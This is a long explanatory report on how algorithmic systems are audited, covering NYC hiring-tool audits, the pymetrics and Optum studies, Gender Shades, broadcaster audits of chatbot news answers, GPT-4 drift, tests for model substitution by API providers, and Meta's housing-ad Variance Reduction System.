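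In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, because the two measure different things. With around 20 ratios per audit, about half of all audits would contain a low one even if only 3% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. The groups in these comparisons are smaller, so chance affects the ratios more.

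Missing demographic data is a more serious problem. Applicants may decline to state their race, and some employers never ask. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing data, for instance from names. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits included applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants are unknown, the rate lies between

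*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. Among the applicants whose sex is known, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. If the other 100 were all women and the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 90 / 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected all of them, the rate would be 190 / 300, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27. The audit is therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage for either women or men.

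At these extremes, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, a larger gap than the four-fifths rule allows. The researchers acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data (records of real applicants). Another 16% used "test data", which the city allows when there are too few records, but it sets no standard for such data. In some of these audits, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In others, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Random scores will show no bias beyond small chance differences, whatever the tool does to real people, so these audits contain no information about the tool. One vendor's audit used only test data,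 and its dashboard showed every result in green.

The scoring rate has a different weakness because it compares groups at the median, and an employer with 2,000 applicants and ten vacancies may interview only those near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. If nine of the ten highest scores belong to men and the employer interviews those ten people, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. The required figures would not reveal this disparity.

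Readers also could not tell whose decisions the audits covered. An employer may rely on an audit that combines records from many companies and many kinds of job if the employer contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. They found matching figures in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because the reports drew on the same analysis. An applicant to one of these companies would learn little from its report about how the tool treats that company's applicants.

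### Auditing the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

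These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the ones in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicate figures. The 32 companies came from lists that the researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All of them had therefore published something, so the sample did not include employers who ignored the law altogether.

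The city had relied on complaints to find violators but received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. A better hotline would probably help only a little, since rejected applicants usually cannot tell that software made the decision.

DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, to consult the city's technology office and to monitor whether employers renew their audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the agency has since gained money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine,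 formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and enforces its laws more aggressively. This describes the agency's work in general, of which hiring software is a small part.

### How pooling hides a gap

Better enforcement would not fix the problem of pooled records, which the rules allow. Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Selected from group X | Selected from group Y | Lower group's impact ratio |
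|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 630 of 900 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.0 (no gap) |
| Job B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.6 (group X) |
| Both jobs pooled | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.91 (group Y) |

The software selects both groups at the same rate for job A, but for job B it selects group X at three-fifths of group Y's rate. In the pooled figures, group Y appears slightly worse off, because 90% of group X applied for job A, which is easier to get, compared with 50% of group Y. Group X's pooled rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, while group Y's is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. The pooled rate depends on which jobs a group applies for as well as on how the software treats that group.

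Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. For example, an employer might select 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If 800 of 1,000 people in group X apply for the first job and 200 for the second, while the numbers are reversed for group Y, the pooled selection rates are 68% for X and 32% for Y, which gives an impact ratio of 0.47.

The city had a practical reason to allow pooling, since a small employer may have only 40 applicants in a year, and a ratio computed from so few is mostly noise. That reason doesn't apply to an auditor with a million records, who can calculate the ratio for each job before considering how to combine them.

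### The pymetrics case

Three groups of researchers each used a different method to examine the models of pymetrics, a hiring vendor. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and processing speed. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those who scored above 0.5 were recommended. On average, 41.8% of applications to a position did not receive a recommendation. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so employers probably rejected most of the unrecommended ones without looking at them.

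In 2021, pymetrics paid for an outside inspection by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, and company staff co-wrote the paper. The team inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. In 2023, researchers at pymetrics published their own analysis, which compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to invite scrutiny under US guidelines.

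*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an external audit based on the kind of company records that usually only insiders can see. The records, from pymetrics, cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers' contract let pymetrics remove confidential information before publication but not block or change the findings.

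When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they got the same result as the company. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They then analyzed each position separately, because the US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

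For the second condition they divided the difference between two groups' selection rates by its standard error and required a result of at least 1.96. In job B above, the difference is 0.20. The rate for both groups together is 280 / 600, or 0.467, so the standard error is

√(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/100 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.055,

and the result is about 3.7. Job B would count.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
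|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is necessary because luck alone will make some gaps look significant. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would give about 39 if applied to 772 positions without any real gap. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be luck and sets a much stricter threshold for the first ones. It aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the corrected figures as the main finding, but point out that a regulator investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected ones.

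Adverse impact also varied by occupation. After correction, it affected Black applicants at 8 of 48 positions in computing and mathematics, but only 2 of 64 in sales. There was little sign of a general disadvantage for women. Adverse impact affected women at 17 positions and men at one.

The affected positions were larger than average. They received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the researchers, gives 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper gives it as a share of applications.) Size partly explains the difference between 10.6% and 25.87%, because the same gap is more likely to be statistically significant at a position with more applicants. The test probably missed gaps at some smaller positions for the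 same reason. If everyone who applied to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

These results are compatible with the company's constraints on its models, because a model can satisfy the four-fifths rule for the people in a training or test set but fail it for later applicants, who may be younger or come from another country. The inspection of seven models examined how pymetrics built them, so finding out what they did in use required a different kind of evidence.

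The result's reliability depends largely on the missing data. Only 40% of applicants gave their race, and the analysis included a position only if at least 30 applicants had done so. The 10.6% is therefore 82 of 772 positions, and the figure for the other 974 is unknown. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the positions and people affected. They are probably right about the totals, because the excluded positions can only add to them. But the percentage could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from people who don't, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask.

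The comparison also slightly exaggerates the gaps between groups, because it measures each group's rate against that of the group that did best at the position, and that group did best partly by luck. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so the US rule is only a benchmark here and many of the decisions fell outside US law. The records end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics, and cover small models trained on game play, so they don't show how the language models that now read résumés treat applicants.

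### Rejected everywhere

Because each applicant had a single identification number, the researchers could also follow people across employers, which an auditor with one company's log can't do. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendations.

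The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, and the observed figures exceeded it for every number of applications. One cause is that the company reused an applicant's game results for any application within 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. A person who applied to two companies using the same model within that period got the same score twice.

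It is harder to say how much of this is a fault, because good judges working separately would also agree about some applicants, and a person unsuited to four jobs should be turned down four times. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues deliberately made the applicants about equally attractive to employers, so one would expect little agreement between employers, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor.

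In a second, more informative test, the company ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, as though each person had applied to all the corresponding positions. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants who got usable results. So those rejected from every position they had actually applied to would have been recommended for others. The researchers also simulated people applying at random to positions related to their real choices. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

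### What hiring records leave out

A log of recommendations can't show whether the recommended people are good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted performance. Tossing a coin for each applicant would produce impact ratios close to 1 without identifying good workers. A tool with a low ratio may select better workers, but the log can't confirm or refute this. Records of the people the employer hired would help a little, but nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed, which is known as the selective labels problem.

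Audits of recorded decisions miss people who never applied. If a company's advertisements mostly reach men, its screening tool can treat the few women who apply fairly and the company will still hire mostly men. The audits also miss people who read that they would have to play games and looked for another job instead. The pymetrics data contained only applications with a score, so somebody who gave up halfway, perhaps because of a disability, does not appear as a rejection. Audits under Local Law 144 also cover only people who have applied for a specific position.

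The records also usually stop before the decision process ends. Pymetrics recommended applicants to recruiters, but Bommasani and colleagues do not know whom the recruiters hired. Those hiring decisions could have narrowed or widened the gap.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals keep better records than employers do of what happens after a decision. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could therefore compare a tool's scores with the patients' later health. The hiring studies could not make an equivalent comparison.

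US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and easier appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many of them use commercial software to find the patients who need help most. At the large hospital in this study, patients with a risk score in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

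Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Around the cut-off for automatic entry, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar. The software did not use race as an input.

This happened because the software's developer had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost over the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting to a doctor and partly because of how doctors treated them. The software correctly predicted these lower costs, and the hospital took them as a sign that Black patients were healthier.

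An audit that compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs in the following year, so the model was well calibrated for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a different ground truth. A larger sample or a more accurate cost model would not have revealed it.

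To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. Whenever a white patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The doctors who reviewed patients with lower scores had corrected only a small part of the gap.

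The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Even the count of illnesses may understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because undiagnosed illnesses are not in the record.

The developer then repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%. This test used stored data and didn't measure how many patients later received more care.

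Newspapers identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019 two New York State regulators asked the company either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked federal agencies and the largest health insurers what they were doing about biased software. In a 2021 guide, Obermeyer and colleagues at the University of Chicago told hospitals to begin by writing down what a score is supposed to measure and what it actually predicts. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule that requires health providers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Providers had to comply by May 2025.

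## Tests run from outside with chosen inputs

The audits of hiring and hospital records relied on logs that an employer, a vendor or a hospital had agreed to share. An outside auditor without a log can make one by sending inputs to the system and saving the outputs. The auditor can do this through the website or app that customers use, or through the system's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The auditor knows exactly what the inputs were, but has to guess what real users would have asked.

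### How such a test works

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men. The auditor writes 100 questions about salary negotiations, each with a job, a city and some years of experience, and makes two versions of each that differ only in whether the user has a woman's or a man's first name. The auditor enters each version in a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Someone who can't see the names records the salary each answer suggests, and the auditor subtracts the women's figure from the men's.

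Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to ask more than once. The gap between men and women may also vary from question to question, for instance because it is larger for lawyers than for nurses. If the auditor asks *m* questions *k* times in each version, the standard error of the average gap is

√(*b*² / *m* + 2*w*² / (*mk*)),

where *b* is the standard deviation of the true gap from one question to another, and *w* is that of the answers to a single question. Suppose *b* is $2,000 and *w* is $5,000. With 100 questions asked once, the standard error is $735, and with ten attempts at each it falls to $300. A hundred attempts would only bring it down to $212, because repetition does nothing about the first term. An auditor who can afford 1,000 attempts per version does better to ask 1,000 questions once, which gives $232. Repeats are still necessary to find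 out whether one particular question produces a gap.

### Paired inputs, simulated accounts and donated data

Paired inputs like these give the clearest evidence of cause when they differ in only one feature, but such pairs are hard to make. A first name can suggest a person's age, class or country of birth as well as their sex, and the auditor may not know which of these the system responded to. A single question in an empty chat also leaves out the history a regular user has built up.

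Simulated accounts, often called sock puppets, can build up such a history. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated TikTok accounts and assigned each a few interests, which the accounts revealed only by lingering on matching videos. TikTok often identified these interests within two hours, and it filled some accounts' feeds with videos about sadness and depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than the bots. That is a reasonable objection to treating the bots' feeds as typical, but the experiment did show that such feeds were possible.

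Data donated by users records real rather than invented behaviour, but donors are volunteers and may not resemble other users. Donated data can also lack a baseline. In 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published volunteers' reports of YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's software had recommended 71% of these videos, but YouTube had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for over 70% of watch time, so the 71% figure alone doesn't show that people regretted recommended videos more often. Mozilla also made a more informative comparison with search, finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Platforms can also block donation projects. In 2021 Facebook shut off the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting ads from volunteers.

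Researchers can also buy ads and record who sees them, as they did in studies of Meta's housing ads.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known outside audit of an AI product is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photo. They assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, because existing collections of test photos contained mostly light-skinned men. They labelled each portrait by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and computed error rates for four subgroups.

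Microsoft's software misclassified 6.3% of all the faces, but 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The other two companies' software misclassified over a third of the darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

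| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The three audited companies had all improved, while the two others, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad as the audited ones had been a year earlier. This is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that publishing the results contributed to the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The audited companies also knew about the photographs and could have tuned their software to that kind of portrait. New photographs would have ruled this out but made the two years harder to compare.

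Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police used its software for. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its feature for guessing a person's sex.

### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

An auditor can mark a face classifier's answers as right or wrong, but needs several criteria and usually human graders to assess a chatbot's answers about the news. Those answers can be accurate but one-sided, or correct but with a link to the wrong article.

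The largest audit of this sort by news organisations is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. Then 271 of their journalists graded 2,709 answers, rating each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

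| Significant fault | Share of all answers | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% | 26% to 67% |
| Sourcing (missing links, or sources that don't support the claim) | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Too little context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2% to 15% |

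Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant faults in the quotations, some of which appeared to be invented. Outdated information was common. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

Gemini had a significant fault in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Nearly all of this difference came from sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, and the other three in no more than 24%. All four had significant accuracy faults at about the same rate, between 18% and 22%.

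Part of the sourcing problem may come from the test's design. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material where possible, and few people ask for news that way. Gemini often used phrases like "according to" the broadcaster without giving a link. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access than usual.

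The choice of questions matters at least as much. The organisers took them from real searches by audiences and kept those on which the most broadcasters had published something. They did not pick questions to trip up the assistants. Even with sourcing faults left out, the share of answers with a significant fault was 9% when the assistants were asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" More questions like the first would have made the total much lower, so the 45% applies only to these 30 questions, and the rate for everything people ask is unknown.

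The journalists could not easily have marked down particular assistants they disliked, because the organisers removed the assistants' names before grading. The German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part, confirms that its journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They may sometimes have guessed, since Copilot's answers were noticeably shorter. They did know that every answer came from AI, and they were judging how a competitor for their audience had used their employers' work. The project teams checked that every significant fault was backed by evidence, which should have removed unfair markings but would not have found faults the graders had missed. Results varied widely between broadcasters, probably because graders differed in strictness and the assistants were better in some languages than in others.

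The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024. The share of its tested answers with a significant fault fell from 51% in that test to 37% in 2025. The real improvement may be larger, because the first test used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones. But the questions also changed, which may have affected the results.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round seems to have appeared, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for assistants running models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

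### Newer tests of the news

A more recent audit used a different measure and found much higher accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search for 14 days in February 2026. Each day a program collected new articles from six of the BBC's regional services and used Gemini 3 Flash to write 150 multiple-choice questions about details in them. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

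These figures aren't comparable with the broadcasters' 45%, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure sourcing, context or tone. Providing answer options also makes the task easier. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, though the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Every model did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The models wrote Hindi fluently, but the search step often returned English pages with different details. One BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, and models that had found English maritime reports answered 10–12%. These answers counted as errors because the article was the ground truth, but they might have been just as useful to someone who wanted to know about sailors rather than about the article. The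 researchers sent all questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely than for a user in India.

Accuracy fell sharply when the questions contained a false detail. The researchers changed one detail of a real event, for example by asking about the six survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the nine victims. A model could answer correctly by rejecting the premise. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The altered set was small, with 100 questions per model, all in English. The researchers treat it as a probe of weaknesses, not an estimate of everyday errors.

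That summer, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested another kind of false premise and got better results. They based 30 questions on propaganda from Russia, China and Iran, including why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, as reported by Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. Fact-checkers tend to write about well-known propaganda, so a chatbot can find a correction, but nobody publishes corrections of details that a researcher has just made up. Unlike the other two tests, NPR's also compared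 the chatbots with what people would otherwise use.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Outsiders can also run the same test twice to find out whether a system has changed. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. The result seemed to confirm many users' complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse.

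The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried composite numbers too, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite" (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, AI Snake Oil). Neither version seemed able to tell primes from composites. On a test made up of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, but both score 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites.

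Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do with a suitable prompt (its capability) from how it responds to a particular prompt (its behaviour). The June version's behaviour had clearly changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost a capability, since neither version had shown one. Another of the paper's tests had a similar flaw. Code passed only if it ran exactly as the model returned it, and the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code.

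Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They attributed it partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84%. That is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it nearly always answered "prime". The size of the original drop was an artefact of the test set, but whether the March version was only guessing is less certain.

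The distinction did little to help companies that had built products on GPT-4, because a prompt that had worked in March could fail in June. Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, was sceptical that the model had become weaker and thought the bigger problem was that OpenAI made changes without documenting them.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A model can also change because a provider replaces it. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely, and customers would find it hard to tell.

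In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a test they called model equality testing. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model, sends the same prompts to the copy and to the API, and collects several answers from each. The test then measures how similar pairs of answers are, for example by counting the positions at which their characters match, and computes

similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two.

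To test whether an API serves the same model as a reference copy, an auditor can measure the average similarity among the copy's answers, among the API's answers, and between the two sets. The auditor then adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If both are the same model, answers should be as similar across the two sets as within each, so the result should be close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, it is 0.22. To check whether chance could explain this result, the auditor shuffles the labels "copy" and "API" many times and recalculates. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original files.

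A difference does not prove that a provider has cheated. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own randomness settings, default instructions and software, usually without publishing them. An auditor who compares an API with a single reference copy may mistake such a choice for a different model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers cheating providers that try to avoid detection by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by mixing answers from two models at random. A test is easy to recognise if it asks the same question many times, so the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ordinary questions and needs only one API answer to each. The auditor generates many answers to the same question with the genuine copy, scores them all, and notes where the API's answer ranks among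 them. Over many questions, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, and bunch together if they are not.

Substitution is harder to detect when a provider uses a cheaper model for only some requests. If that share is 5%, an auditor who collects 20 answers has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none from the cheaper model. With 100 answers that chance is below 1%, but only about five will come from the cheaper model, too few to change an average much. *API-TAIL* instead examines the tail of the distribution, meaning the few answers that the genuine model would have been least likely to write, after adjusting for the provider's randomness setting.

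Most of these methods require a genuine copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify a hosted model using only the summaries of its reasoning that some services show users. Without a copy, an outsider can also compare a service's current answers with its past ones. This reveals a change, but not whether the provider swapped the model or altered its instructions.

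### Public trackers

Several websites now make that comparison every day. By January 2026 the company MarginLab was running about 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and publishing the share it solved. Such trackers attract attention when users complain that a model has got worse. Users made such complaints about Claude in 2025, and Anthropic traced some of them to bugs.

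With only 50 tasks, the agent's score on a single day has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points if it normally solves 60% of them, so a fall to 50% would usually look like random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a tracker needs about 190 results, or nearly four days' worth. Because the tracker tests every day, a 5% false alarm rate would also produce about 18 false reports of decline a year for a model that never changes.

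Repeating the same tasks keeps the difficulty constant, which makes one day easier to compare with the next. But the tracker could miss faults that those tasks don't expose, such as one that affects long conversations, a particular language or customers on another set of servers. It also becomes less useful as models improve, because an agent that solves all 50 tasks can get somewhat worse at harder work without failing any of them.

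## Meta's housing ads: a company measure, a reviewer and an outside test

Outside auditors usually choose their own measure, so the audited company can object that they chose the wrong one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can't easily make this objection about its housing ads, because in January 2023 it agreed with the US Justice Department on how to measure whether different groups see them. Meta then reported the figures, a consulting firm recomputed them, and academics bought ads to test the system.

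### How the skew came to light

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, for example adults living near Atlanta. Meta's software then picks which of those people see it. Early criticism was about the advertiser's choice. In 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers could exclude users by race. In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by fair-housing groups and agreed to remove such options for housing ads.

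That year Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* that Meta's software could skew an ad's audience even if the advertiser targeted everybody alike. They bought job ads with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, ads for lumber jobs one that was 90% men, and ads for taxi companies one that was 75% Black. The audiences of their housing ads also differed by race. In another test they used almost fully transparent pictures, which looked blank to people but which software could still read. Meta still showed the stereotypically male pictures mostly to men, so its software was using the ad's content, and not just people's clicks, to decide who saw it.

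The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, sex and other traits. The two sides settled the same day, and a court approved the settlement on 27 June. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but accepted a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. It also gave up a tool that directed housing ads to people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and promised to build a Variance Reduction System.

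### How the system works

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta picks an ad. Whenever a user is about to see one, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score.

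Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01, and the software predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click on it. The ad is worth 0.07 for a woman and 0.05 for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.06, only women will see the ad for the flat.

The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number that it can raise or lower. A multiplier of 1.5 would bring the ad's value for the man to 0.07, and he would see it too. The software receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of how far the ad's audience is off balance, but not the individual user's sex or race. It then predicts whether a higher or a lower bid would help. Advertisers see neither the multiplier nor its effect on what they pay.

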